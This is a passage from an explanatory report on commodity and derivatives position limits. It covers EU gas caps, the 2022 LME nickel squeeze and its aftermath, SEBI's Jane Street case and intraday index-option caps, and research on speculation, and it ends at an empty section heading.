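July 2022 is also an unusual starting point. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and was cutting its gas deliveries, and energy companies faced a surge in margin calls. Higher margins drove small traders out of silver in 1979, and something similar may have raised the share of the largest gas traders in 2022. If so, the later fall in their share was a return to normal and might have happened without a cap.

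The combined share of the ten largest holders is a poor measure of a position limit's effect. If ten holders have 50 percent between them, each could have 5 percent, or one could have 30 percent. The ten may also include companies that the limit does not restrain because they have hedging exemptions.

The evidence that traders cut their positions when near the cap is better, because it concerns the traders at risk of reaching it. It suggests that they took the cap seriously. But positions can also shrink because contracts expire or traders take profits, and the Commission did not compare these cases with similar positions in uncapped contracts. Compliance also does not show that a cap is at the right level, since traders would also comply with one that was far too low.

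A trader who cut a position on an EU exchange might also have rebuilt it elsewhere, as Amaranth did when NYMEX ordered it to reduce its positions. The reports the Commission used would not necessarily have shown this.

In early 2022 the EU lifted the caps on all the smaller non-farm contracts but kept them on Dutch gas, which allows a useful comparison. If the largest holders' share rose in the contracts that lost their caps but fell in Dutch gas, that would be evidence that limits reduce concentration. The energy crisis began at almost the same time and would complicate the comparison, but it affected both groups. The lack of such a comparison also weakens the Commission's view that the 2021 change helped energy derivatives markets grow.

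A second European Commission document, *Ensuring well-functioning gas markets* (2026), examined trading in Dutch gas derivatives on EU venues. The task force behind it, which included ESMA and the EU's energy regulator, concluded that concentration raised no concerns about the orderly functioning of the market, even during the crisis. If that is right, the drop in concentration is less important, because the limits did not fix an existing problem, although they may have helped to prevent one.

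None of this shows whether position limits could have kept European gas cheap in 2022. In its response to the consultation, ESMA stressed that position limits are not meant to cap prices, and it attributed the price spike mainly to the geopolitical situation and to supply and demand.

### Positions on exchanges outside the EU

EU law is unclear about whether a trader must count contracts on exchanges outside the EU toward an EU cap. Suppose the cap on a gas contract is 10,000 lots, and a trader holds 8,000 on an EU exchange and 8,000 in an equivalent contract elsewhere. If only the first position counts, the trader is within the limit despite holding 16,000 lots in total. The Commission noted that this uncertainty could encourage firms to trade outside the EU.

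It has proposed to settle the question in a larger package on market supervision. Positions that EU investment firms and their clients hold in equivalent contracts outside the EU would count toward the cap, which would put the trader in the example 6,000 lots over.

The proposal would close the gap for only some traders. It would not cover a foreign fund that trades on a foreign exchange through a foreign broker. ESMA says traders from outside the EU have a significant presence in Dutch gas. EU regulators also cannot always identify the final holder behind a non-EU firm.

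Much would depend on how narrowly regulators define an equivalent contract. For private contracts, the EU's test is about as narrow as the American one for swaps. In 2019 ESMA noted that very few private contracts had met the definition then in force. If regulators apply a similar test to foreign exchanges, an exchange could avoid the cap by slightly changing its contract's terms.

The package is not yet law. Member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026), but the European Parliament must also agree. CEER (2026), an association of national energy regulators, has objected to "a more restrictive recalibration of position limits" in the package and wants to see the effects of recent reforms before legislators make further changes.

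ESMA has asked for a different extension, to the gas and power contracts on organised trading facilities that the 2018 limits did not cover. It argues they carry exactly the same risks as contracts subject to limits. Because they are outside financial law, a national regulator also has no legal basis to count them when estimating how much gas is left for everyone else to deliver.

### Should exchanges set the limits?

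In the United States, exchanges set the limits for contracts without a federal cap, and in July 2026 British exchanges took over setting limits from the national regulator. *EU lags UK on commodity position limits*, a June 2026 article on Risk.net, reports that the German energy company RWE wants the EU to do the same. Exchanges know their markets and can adjust a limit quickly, whereas an EU regulator has to follow a common method and obtain ESMA's opinion.

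ESMA and the Commission reject the idea of letting exchanges set the limits because Dutch gas trades on two competing exchanges. A single regulator currently sets one cap for both. If one exchange set that cap, it would also be limiting trading on its rival. If each set its own, the one with the higher cap could attract the largest traders. ESMA pointed out that Britain does not have this problem, because no two British venues compete in the same capped contract.

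This is a strong objection to letting competing exchanges set the caps on gas. It is weaker for German power, which has a cap on only one exchange. But even a single exchange earns fees from large traders, and NYMEX repeatedly raised Amaranth's accountability levels in 2006 when it could have ordered the fund to reduce its positions.

Respondents to the consultation also disagreed on the narrower question of who should approve exemptions. Some companies complained that applying to a regulator was burdensome, and 57 percent of respondents suggested giving the job to exchanges. Five exchanges and two exchange associations opposed this. The European Commission is considering a compromise in which exchanges would process applications that require little judgment, while regulators would receive reports and regularly review the decisions.

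## What an exchange cannot see: nickel in 2022 and large-trader reporting

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's largest market for industrial metals, is one of the British exchanges that took over position limits in July 2026. In March 2022 the price of nickel there almost quadrupled in three trading days, and the exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades. Many of the sellers at the center of the crisis held their positions partly or wholly in private contracts with banks, and the exchange could not see those contracts. The fullest account is an independent review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which LME (2023) published.

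### Producers who sold what they could not deliver

One LME nickel contract, or lot, covers 6 tonnes of metal that is at least 99.8 percent pure. Only about a quarter of the world's nickel is that pure. Half is nickel pig iron, an alloy for making stainless steel that contains 3 to 14 percent nickel. Pig iron has no futures market, so some of its producers hedge by selling LME contracts. The hedge works while pig iron and LME prices move together, but a producer cannot deliver pig iron to an LME warehouse.

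By early 2022 four traders were each short between 13,000 and 24,000 lots, and the largest position was 144,000 tonnes. Press reports named the Chinese producer Tsingshan as one of the large sellers, though Oliver Wyman did not name the holders. Of the ten largest short positions, two were entirely on the exchange, three were entirely in private contracts, and five were split about evenly between the two. Each holder dealt with an average of five LME member banks and brokers, and one dealt with twelve.

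In a typical private deal, a producer sells nickel forward to a bank. The bank would then lose money if the price fell, so it sells futures on the exchange. The exchange sees a short position in the bank's name, often netted against the bank's business with other customers.

Meanwhile, the nickel available for delivery in LME warehouses fell from 173,000 tonnes in September 2021 to 80,000 by February 24, 2022, enough for ten days of world demand. Three holders owned 89 percent of it.

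### Three trading days

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and traders feared sanctions on Russian nickel. On Friday, March 4, some smaller producers began to buy back their short positions, and nickel rose faster than other metals.

A trader short 20,000 lots loses $120 million for every $1,000 rise in the price of a tonne. Between the morning of March 4 and the close on Monday, March 7, nickel rose from about $27,000 to $50,300 a tonne, a loss of $2.8 billion for such a trader. Like Philipp Brothers in silver, the trader has to pay the loss in cash long before selling the metal. Pig iron producers were worse off, because the price of their own product had not kept up with LME nickel, and was already $6,700 a tonne lower by March 3.

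Customers began to miss margin payments on their private contracts, and by March 8 they owed LME members almost $6 billion. The missed payments affected trading on the exchange because banks had hedged the private contracts there. A bank that had bought nickel from a producer and sold futures to match was protected only as long as the producer paid. If the producer defaulted, the bank would be left with a losing short position on the exchange, so it bought futures to close that position. Members' own accounts made up 46 percent of the buying from March 4 to 8. Nearly three quarters of that came from members whose customers had missed margin calls of more than $10 million.

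Oliver Wyman calls this a short squeeze, which can happen without a dominant buyer because margin calls alone can force short sellers to buy. The review did not examine whether anyone had also manipulated the price.

On Tuesday, March 8, traders with short positions bought only about 1,400 lots, roughly an eighth of a normal day's trading. That was enough to push the price from $50,000 to $101,365 by 6:08 a.m., because almost nobody would sell. When the two main buyers stopped, the price fell to about $80,000 within half an hour.

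*Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the High Court judgment on the episode, describes the exchange's decisions that morning. At 7:24 a risk manager circulated an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00, and the clearing house expected at least five of them to default. The LME halted nickel trading at 8:15. At 12:05 it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight.

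The executives had considered letting the trades stand but charging margin at Monday's closing price. The head of the clearing house refused, because the clearing house might then hold too little collateral. They decided against repricing the trades, since the parties might never have agreed to the new prices. Nobody could say when the market had become disorderly, so they cancelled trades back to Monday's close.

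The cancellation spared traders who had bought at the top and erased the profits of those who had sold to them. The hedge fund Elliott put its loss at $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own at $15 million. Both sued and lost. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that the Court of Appeal also ruled against Elliott, and that Judge Stephen Males called the price move "a once in a generation event". The courts decided that the LME had the power to cancel the trades, but not whether it should have let the positions grow.

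### Why the caps did not bind

Nickel had position limits in 2022 under EU rules that Britain had kept after Brexit. The caps were 25,150 lots in the spot month and 80,200 in other months. They legally covered equivalent private contracts too, although some traders believed that many private deals fell outside them. None of the largest positions came near a breach. The higher cap allowed one trader to hold 481,000 tonnes, six times the metal in LME warehouses and about a sixth of the world's annual consumption.

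A tighter cap that counted only exchange positions would also have missed much of the problem. Suppose the cap is 6,000 lots and a producer wants to be short 20,000. It sells 4,000 lots privately to each of five banks, and each bank sells 4,000 lots of futures on the exchange. Each bank's exchange position is within the cap, and the producer has no exchange account.

The four largest sellers would have exceeded a tight cap on combined exchange and private positions, but they could probably have claimed a hedging exemption. Their positions usually came to less than a year's output, which is ordinary for a producer. An exemption assumes that the hedge matches the commercial risk, but in nickel it matched poorly.

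The LME also had an accountability level of 6,000 lots, which applied to a trader's position for a single delivery date and to the trader's net position across all dates. On March 4 five short positions on the exchange exceeded it, the largest at 16,500 lots. The LME routinely questioned traders who exceeded the level for one date, because it was watching for corners, but not those who exceeded it only in total. It had never used the level to make a trader reduce a position. Its managers told Oliver Wyman that when they looked at particular large positions, the part on the exchange was big enough to seem like the trader's whole position.

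### Daily reports to the regulator

Under large-trader reporting in the United States, brokers and clearing firms send the CFTC daily reports on the largest futures and options traders (CFTC, 2024). Traders also file a form about their business and who controls their accounts. The agency can then add up what one trader holds at several brokers, which no single broker can do. One LME member complained to Oliver Wyman that it could not judge its own risk because it did not know the full size of its customers' positions.

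A supervisor with daily reports can watch a position grow while it is still below the cap and compare it with the supply left in the warehouses. The nickel caps, by contrast, did not tighten as stocks fell by half. Reports also cover hedgers, who are exempt from caps, and investigators can later use them to reconstruct who bought and when.

But a position report shows a trader's contracts, not the trader's ability to pay for them. Two of the short positions in nickel were especially large compared with their holders' financial resources, which a list of lots would not have revealed. Oliver Wyman therefore recommended that members also tell the LME when a customer misses a large margin call.

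For years, firms sent the US reports as lines of 80 characters, a layout from the early days of business computing that could not describe complex contracts. A 2024 rule replaced this format and gave firms until June 3, 2026 to change over (CFTC, 2024).

### What the public sees

The CFTC's weekly Commitments of Traders report gives the public position totals for groups such as commercial hedgers and speculators. According to the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions*, the report breaks down each Tuesday's open interest for markets in which at least 20 traders hold positions large enough to report. This minimum excludes the smallest markets, where one holder can most easily dominate.

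The reports began in 1962, covering 13 farm commodities once a month, and became weekly in 2000. The public report stopped during the 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025, although brokers kept filing daily reports, according to MNI's *US cash opening calls* (2025). The figures for September 30 appeared on November 19, almost seven weeks late.

In October 2026 the CFTC announced that it would publish its commitment of traders report twice a week by the end of the year. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback* that the agency also plans to cut the delay between collecting the figures and releasing them from three days to two. A grain trade association had asked for both changes because farmers, grain handlers and processors use the report when they hedge. At the end of November the report was still weekly.

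Faster totals help hedgers judge whether speculators are mostly long or short, but they would not have exposed a position like those in nickel. Naming the holders probably would not have helped either. Bloomberg reported on February 14, 2022 that Tsingshan and other Chinese producers had large short positions, and that an unnamed buyer held at least half of the LME's nickel. Most traders believed the report and became reluctant to sell, since they might lose money when the producers had to buy. Publicity exposes a cornerer's plan but also shows everyone that a seller is trapped, which is a good reason to send names to a supervisor and only totals to the public.

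### New rules in Britain and the EU

After the crisis the LME introduced a daily price limit of 15 percent and made its members report private positions regularly. Under that limit, nickel could have risen only to about $33,000 on March 7, 2022, instead of $50,300. Some traders told Oliver Wyman that the price would have reached the same level over more days. Others thought the extra time would have let companies arrange loans or find off-exchange buyers for their positions.

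The new British regime came from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the country's markets, and took effect on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FAQs* (2025), exchanges now set limits for 14 "critical" contracts:

- Six LME metals: aluminium, copper, lead, nickel, tin and zinc.
- Eight contracts on ICE's London exchange: cocoa, robusta coffee, white sugar, feed wheat, gasoil, UK natural gas, and Brent and West Texas crude oil.

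All of these except West Texas crude had limits before. An exchange must satisfy the FCA that its limits meet the new standards and must review them at least once a year. It must also set accountability thresholds for the spot month, and may set them for other months. The FCA can still impose limits itself in exceptional cases.

The new caps count only contracts on the same exchange, so private contracts no longer count toward them. Instead, exchanges can obtain data on private positions. The FCA first proposed to specify when traders had to report these positions, but the final rules let each exchange decide what data it needs. The FCA's stated aim in *Reforming the commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025) is to give exchanges "a clearer picture of market risks" from private trading.

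The reform makes the data more important than before. A new exemption lets a bank leave out of its total the futures that offset a private deal with a hedging customer, and the nickel producers' risk reached the LME through futures of this kind. The reform also tightens the exemption for hedgers. An exchange should refuse one if the trader could not unwind the position in an orderly way, and must consider capping exempt positions according to the trader's creditworthiness.

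The LME proposed to go further. FX News Group's *LME publishes update on its approach to position management* describes plans that include a threshold for a trader's total position across all delivery dates, the measure the LME had not followed up on in 2022. Members would report their customers' positions down to the final customer, so that a chain of intermediaries could not hide who was short.

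The LME lets a trader keep a large holding, but a trader who owns more than a set share of the metal available for delivery must lend to sellers who are short of it, at a capped price. The LME temporarily lowered the threshold from 50 percent to 30 percent during an aluminium squeeze in November 2026 (信報財經新聞 [Hong Kong Economic Journal], *LME收緊大額倉位規定 以緩解鋁市場挾倉壓力*, 2026). A rule that applies to a single holder would not necessarily have worked for nickel in 2022, when three holders owned 89 percent between them. Oliver Wyman suggested also applying the rule when two holders together have more than 70 percent.

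In the EU, a new system for weekly position reports began on September 3, 2026. Exchanges and other trading venues that list commodity or emission allowance derivatives submit the reports, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA confirms weekly commodity derivatives position reporting to go live* (2026). The system was due in April, but ESMA found problems in the final tests.

### Fewer reports on American swaps

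The CFTC began collecting daily reports on physical commodity swaps in 2011, when it had no other data on swaps, and stopped in July 2026. Flanagan (2011), in *CFTC Provides Relief from Large Trader Rule*, wrote that the reports were meant to identify significant traders, reconstruct market events and support enforcement cases.

The rule set conditions under which it would lapse. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, argued in its *Petition for Repeal of a Rule (17 C.F.R. § 13.1)* (2025) that these had been met, and repeated its request for repeal with two other trade associations in May 2026. According to FTF News, the CFTC agreed that the reports duplicated the swap trade records it now receives, and its officials said they made limited use of the reports.

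The argument about duplication is sound if the agency can reliably turn trade records into positions. To do that, its staff have to add up every live swap, allow for amendments and early terminations, and match the trader's name across dealers. An error in any step gives the wrong total. The point about limited use is weaker. The LME also made limited use of its accountability levels, and staff may ignore a report either because they have a better source or because nobody is looking for large positions in swaps.

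### Seeing a position and acting on it

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, said the exchange had struggled partly because private positions were not transparent, according to SCMP's *HKEX-owned London Metal Exchange should tighten rules*. Oliver Wyman partly supports this, concluding that the LME could have found the large private positions behind some of the accounts if it had followed up every trader over the 6,000-lot level. On this view, an exchange with full information does not need a tight cap, which would stop large producers from hedging most of their output.

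However, the LME did not act on much of what it could see. It knew which positions exceeded its own level, and the press had reported the rest three weeks before the crisis. At 4 p.m. on March 7, when nickel had risen by more than half that day and aluminium had hardly moved, an LME committee discussed whether the price still reflected the supply of physical metal. It decided that fear of sanctions explained the rise, and Chamberlain considered the market orderly. By 5:50 the next morning, he had concluded that it was disorderly.

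NYMEX knew Amaranth's share of its gas market for months, and the Treasury took seven weeks to follow up a suspicious bid in 1991. Supervisors in such cases are not always careless, because the trader usually has a believable explanation, and in the nickel case it was probably true. Ordering a trader to reduce a position also becomes riskier as the danger grows. If the LME had told a producer in late February 2022 to buy back 20,000 lots, almost two days of the whole market's trading, the order might have set off the squeeze.

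Intervention would have been least disruptive in the autumn of 2021, when stocks were twice as high and sellers were under little pressure, but that was also when a supervisor had the least reason to intervene. A hard cap has an advantage here because it applies even when the market is calm, without anyone having to decide that something is wrong. Reporting is still needed to enforce the cap and to find positions it does not cover.

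The British rule on hedging exemptions is a sensible attempt to combine the two. If an exchange asks, before granting an exemption, whether the trader could unwind the position, it can refuse while the position is still small, without forcing anyone to buy. But a producer who sells entirely through private contracts needs no exemption, and if it uses enough banks, the banks may not need one either. The exchange will then learn of the position only if it has asked for the data, and even then will have no cap to enforce.

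## Caps beforehand or penalties afterwards: Indian index options in 2025

The LME could not see many of the positions behind the nickel crisis. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's stock markets, had minute-by-minute records of the American trading firm Jane Street's trades on Indian exchanges, but it has spent more than two years trying to interpret them. In July 2025 it accused the firm of manipulating a share index and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million. Two months later it capped the positions a trader may hold during the day, a rule it can enforce without establishing the trader's motive.

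### The trades of January 17, 2024

Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, had twelve members at the time. Options on it expired every week and settled in cash based on the index's closing value. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option gains value when it falls, so a trader who buys puts and sells calls is betting on a fall.

On January 17, 2024, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times trading in the twelve shares in the index, after adjusting the options for how much their prices move with the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. These figures come from SEBI's interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

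The index opened about 1,550 points down that morning, at 46,574, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47 Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the bank shares and futures on them, and accounted for 15 to 25 percent of the trading in nearly all of them. Over the same period it used options to add 321 billion rupees to its bet against the index, 7.3 times the value of those purchases. In the afternoon it sold almost all the shares and futures, and the index closed at 46,064. The firm lost 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 6.6 billion on options expiring that day.

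SEBI alleges that Jane Street's morning purchases held the index up, making puts cheap and calls expensive while the firm was buying puts and selling calls, and that its afternoon sales then pushed the index down. On SEBI's account, the loss on the shares was the cost of the scheme. With 321 billion rupees of options, Jane Street needed to improve its average price by only 0.19 percent, or about 90 index points, to recover that loss.

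SEBI found the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days it examined. It alleges that on the other three, the firm pushed the index near the close in the direction that benefited its options. On July 10, 2024, according to Moneylife, the firm sold 28 billion rupees of shares and futures in the last two hours while it held a 442 billion rupee bet against the index.

### How strong the evidence is

The size of the options position is SEBI's best evidence. Jane Street told its staff in July 2025 that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, in which a firm buys the cheaper of two equivalent positions and sells the other. If options imply a higher index than the share prices do, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. But the two sides should be about the same size. Arbitrage could explain at most a seventh of the options Jane Street added that morning, and the rest was a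 bet that the index would fall.

But betting on a fall is legal, and the index might have fallen anyway, given the bad news from HDFC Bank. SEBI therefore has to show that the share trades moved the index, and its evidence for this is weaker. It added up every rise in price that occurred when Jane Street bought, and concluded that the firm's share trades contributed 49,048 points that morning to an index that stood at about 47,000. The total is so large because each time the firm bought at a higher price and the price then slipped back, SEBI attributed the rise to Jane Street and the fall to everyone else. This measure shows that the firm bought aggressively, but not how far it moved the index.

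The first eight minutes of trading provide stronger evidence. The index rose by about 600 points while Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees of the six largest shares and their futures, and added more than 15 times that amount to its options bet. But 240 of those points came in the first minute, when, according to SEBI's own figures, other traders caused most of the rise in HDFC Bank's share price.

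SEBI took 17 of the 18 days in its sample from the 30 on which Jane Street made the most money in Bank Nifty options. If the firm had traded the same way on other days and lost money, the sample would not include those days.

### Where the case stands

The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025) reports that Jane Street made 433 billion rupees from index options between January 2023 and March 2025. The impounded sum is about 11 percent of that. After losses elsewhere, the firm's overall gain in India was about 365 billion rupees ($4.3 billion), according to Fortune (2025).

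SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from Indian securities markets without first hearing the firm, then lifted the ban after the firm put the money in escrow. Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, where it denied manipulation in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It also argues that earlier inquiries by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence against it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). The exchange reported on the firm's trading in November 2024, and SEBI set up its own team a month later. If the exchange studied the same trades and found nothing wrong, that supports the firm's case, though SEBI's team may have investigated more thoroughly.

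The immediate dispute is over Jane Street's request for order records that identify who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI told the tribunal that the names were irrelevant because it had not alleged collusion. The tribunal finished hearing this argument on October 21, 2026 and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said the case was still at the investigative stage, 33 months after the January 2024 trades.

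### Why a smaller position weakens the motive

A cap works without any finding about motive because it changes what manipulation can earn. Suppose a trader holds a cash-settled position that gains L dollars for each point the final price rises. To push the price up, the trader has to buy the underlying shares. A bigger push requires more shares, and the trader loses more on each one when the price falls back. The cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the push. If the push is d points, the cost is k·d², where k is large in a market that is hard to move. The trader's profit is:

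profit = L·d − k·d²

Pushing one point further earns L and costs about 2k·d, so the trader stops where the two are equal, at d = L/2k. The profit is then L²/2k − L²/4k = L²/4k.

Suppose k is $10,000 and the trader gains $1 million per point. The most profitable push is 50 points, which earns $50 million and costs $25 million, leaving a profit of $25 million. If a cap halves the position, the most profitable push falls by half to 25 points, and the profit falls by three quarters to $6.25 million.

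Under this formula, Bank Nifty options were a tempting target because the deep options market allowed a very large L, while the much thinner share market kept k low.

Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position Limits for Cash-Settled Derivative Contracts*, derive limits along these lines, from what a manipulator could gain given how hard the underlying market is to move. In the notation used here, a regulator that will accept a distortion of at most D points should set the cap at:

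L = 2k·D

With k at $10,000 and a tolerance of 10 points, the cap is $200,000 per point. The cap can double in a market that is twice as hard to move.

The rule depends on the regulator knowing k, which can fall sharply on a quiet day. The trader must have no accomplices or similar positions elsewhere, and must already hold the position when the push begins. The cost must also rise with the square of the push, but many studies of large orders find that price impact grows roughly with the square root of order size. In that case the cost rises with the cube of the push, and halving the position reduces the distortion by only 29 percent and the profit by 65 percent. A cap would still help, but the regulator would have to set it lower to get the same result.

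### SEBI's limits

According to a SEBI consultation paper, India already limited positions in index options but counted them at face value. The new limits weight each option by how much its price moves with the index, as American limits do. SEBI proposed the caps in February 2025, before its order against Jane Street, and adopted higher caps than it had proposed.

| Limit on one trader's options on one index | Proposed, February 2025 | Adopted |
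|---|---|---|
| End of day, net | 5 billion rupees | 15 billion rupees |
| End of day, gross | 15 billion | 100 billion on each side |
| During the day, net | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| During the day, gross | 25 billion | 100 billion on each side |

*Figures from SEBI.*

In May 2025, SEBI's *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025) adopted only the end-of-day caps and asked exchanges to monitor positions during the day. An end-of-day cap does little on an expiry day because the expiring options no longer exist when the exchange counts positions. After the Jane Street order, SEBI's *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025) added the intraday caps, which took effect on October 1, 2025.

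The net cap restricts a simple bet on the index's direction. NSE's *Standard Operating Procedure for Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2025) gives an example of a trader with 61.6 billion rupees of long exposure and 6.75 billion of short exposure. The net position of 54.9 billion exceeds the net cap, although the long and short exposures are each well within the gross cap. The gross cap restricts traders who buy both calls and puts near the current index level. They have almost no net exposure but gain if the index moves far in either direction, so they have a reason to push it.

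Jane Street's bet against Bank Nifty peaked at 466 billion rupees on January 17, 2024, about nine times the new intraday cap. Global Trading's *SEBI caps positions at a tenth of Jane Street’s trades* makes a similar comparison. If the cost of moving the index rises with the square of the distance moved, the new cap would have cut the most profitable distortion to about a ninth of its size and the profit from it to about an 87th.

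Exchanges check compliance with the intraday cap at four or more random moments, including one between 2:45 and 3:30 p.m. A trader who is over the limit gets 15 minutes to come back under it, except at the last check. These checks could miss a position that lasts 20 minutes, though they would have caught Jane Street's, which was over 50 billion rupees for most of January 17. On ordinary days, the exchange only asks a trader who breaches the cap for their reasons, so the cap is in effect an accountability level. On expiry days it becomes a hard limit with penalties, which began in December 2025.

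SEBI also applies the caps to each tax number, and each of the four Jane Street companies has its own. Unless exchanges add related companies' positions together, the four could hold positions totalling 200 billion rupees. The interim order treats them as a single group, but the circulars that set the caps do not mention groups.

A trader may exceed the caps on bearish positions by the value of the shares it owns, and the caps on bullish positions by the value of its cash and government bonds. If a trader breaches a cap during the day, the exchange checks its shareholdings after that day's trades have settled. Shares that a trader buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon therefore don't raise its limit.

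The caps are also the same for every index, although L = 2k·D implies a higher cap for an index that is harder to move. SEBI did follow that logic for options and futures on single shares. It tied the limit on total positions in a share to the value of shares traded for delivery each day, so thinly traded shares get tighter limits.

This matters because k is low in a small share, so a modest position is enough to make manipulation profitable. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related entities of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit from options on them, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The caps on index options do not apply to such trades.

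A regulator can also raise k. SEBI now requires indexes like Bank Nifty to have at least 14 members, with none above 20 percent of the index, so a trader has to move more shares. In September 2026 it proposed changing the price at which expiring contracts settle, with a blended average price as one option, according to Amar Ujala's *वायदा बाजार में सेटलमेंट का बदलेगा नियम* (2026). A manipulator has to keep pushing the price for longer if the average covers a longer period. New settlement rules are due to start on December 7, 2026, according to Moneycontrol's *F&O Trading Rules* (2026).

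### The argument for penalties

Pirrong prefers punishing manipulation afterwards to capping positions, because a cap restricts every large trader every day, although few of them would ever manipulate a price. A corner leaves evidence that a court can examine. The price of the expiring contract jumps above the price of later ones, the commodity arrives from unusual places, and both reverse when the corner ends. Manipulators usually have money and trade through brokers who keep records, so courts can identify them and collect a large fine. A high enough fine deters manipulation without burdening honest traders.

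The Indian caps seem to affect few traders. According to the broker Zerodha, SEBI's study of the 50 largest holders found that they would have exceeded a cap of 5 billion rupees in about 11 percent of the instances it checked. The final end-of-day cap is three times as high. But the largest holders include firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, and smaller traders depend on them. FIA supported the aim of SEBI's proposals but asked for changes.

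Pirrong's point about evidence is much stronger for corners than for index options. A corner in soybeans leaves physical evidence, such as barges travelling the wrong way. A push of 90 points in an index that moved more than 1,200 points in a day leaves none, so a regulator has to argue from the pattern of trades, which can often be explained innocently.

### The American record

To win a manipulation case in the United States, the CFTC has traditionally had to prove four things: the trader could move the price, the price was artificial, the trader caused the artificial price, and the trader intended to cause it. Since 2011 it has also been able to bring fraud-based cases, where proving recklessness is enough. Contested cases under the older test have taken a long time.

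| Market | Year of trading | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago wheat | 1971 | CFTC dismissed it in 1987 |
| Silver | 1979–80 | Bunker Hunt settled in 1989 |
| Electricity futures | 1998 | Appeals court upheld the CFTC's decision in 2009 |
| Natural gas | 2006 | Brian Hunter settled with the CFTC in 2014 |
| Interest-rate swap futures | 2011 | Judge ruled against the CFTC in 2018 |

The electricity case, which Pirrong counts as the CFTC's only courtroom win, resembles SEBI's theory about Jane Street. A New York trader pushed futures settlement prices on behalf of a client that held private contracts tied to those prices. Recorded phone calls helped show his intent. Without recordings, the agency has to infer intent from the trades.

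The CFTC tried to prove manipulation in the swap futures case. The trading firm DRW had repeatedly placed bids during the minutes that set the daily settlement price, while holding a large position that gained when that price rose. The judge accepted that the firm bid what it believed the contract was worth, and found that the CFTC had not shown the price was artificial. He may well have been right, but the case shows how hard it is to distinguish manipulation from honest trading by someone with a stake in the price.

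Settlements can be much quicker. Salomon Brothers agreed to pay $290 million nine months after it disclosed its false bids, but it had confessed, and a false bid is easier to prove than an artificial price.

Late penalties also leave much of the harm uncompensated. A court can order a manipulator to compensate someone like Minpeco, which knew what it had lost in silver. But if SEBI is right about January 17, 2024, the victims are spread among 1.6 million participants in the options market, some of whom gained because they happened to be on the same side as Jane Street. The escrowed money does not compensate anyone while the case continues. A long case also harms a firm that turns out to be innocent, because SEBI took its money before it could defend itself.

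### How a cap and a penalty work together

The formula can also include a penalty. Let F be the fine a manipulator expects, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Manipulation is then profitable only if L²/4k exceeds F, so a cap of 2√(k·F) removes the motive. With k at $10,000 and an expected fine of $6.25 million, that cap is $500,000 per point. If the regulator doubles the expected fine, it can raise the cap by 41 percent, giving honest traders more room.

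A fine has to exceed the gains to deter manipulation. A trader who would only have to give back the profit if caught loses nothing by trying. Indian law allows SEBI to fine a manipulator up to three times the profit and take the profit as well. Even at that maximum, manipulation pays on average if the chance of a successful case is below one in four. The CFTC's record suggests that the odds are often worse than that when the trader contests the case and the evidence is a pattern of trades. This makes a cap more valuable for index options than for markets where a corner would leave clear evidence.

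## What the evidence says about manipulation, volatility and price spikes

Economists have studied speculation in futures markets for decades, but they have rarely tested position limits. Most published studies test whether speculators move prices or make them more volatile. Far fewer examine what happens when a regulator or an exchange imposes, raises or removes a limit. People on both sides of the debate often cite studies of speculation as if they settled what limits do.

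Evidence that speculators do no harm on average can't show that position limits are unnecessary, because a limit restricts each trader and not speculators as a whole. One speculator can still corner a market.

### Index funds and the price rises of 2007 and 2008

Corn, soybean and wheat futures reached record prices in 2007 and 2008, and oil peaked in July 2008. Investors were also putting money into commodity indexes during those years, more than $160 billion by a 2008 CFTC estimate. The hedge fund manager Michael Masters argued that their buying had created bubbles in futures prices, which arbitrage then carried over to the prices of physical grain and oil. Masters proposed capping speculators as a group at 25 to 35 percent of open interest, according to Cao's undergraduate thesis, *Does Speculation Make Commodity Spot Markets More Volatile?* (2022).

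The best early evidence of a link between index investment and commodity prices came from Tang and Xiong's *Index Investment and Financialization of Commodities* (2011). They found that as index investment grew, the prices of other US commodities moved more and more closely with oil, and that this change was much larger for commodities in the two most popular indexes. World economic growth should have affected commodities inside and outside the indexes similarly, so the difference suggests that index investment contributed. But prices can move together without being too high.

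Till (2013), in *An Update on the Debate over Commodity Futures Position Limits*, cites CFTC data showing that index investment in oil, measured in contracts, fell between the end of December 2007 and the end of June 2008, while the price was climbing toward its peak. This counts against Masters and others who blame index funds for the last months of the rise, but it leaves open whether the funds raised oil prices in earlier years or affected grain prices.

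### What a Granger test can miss

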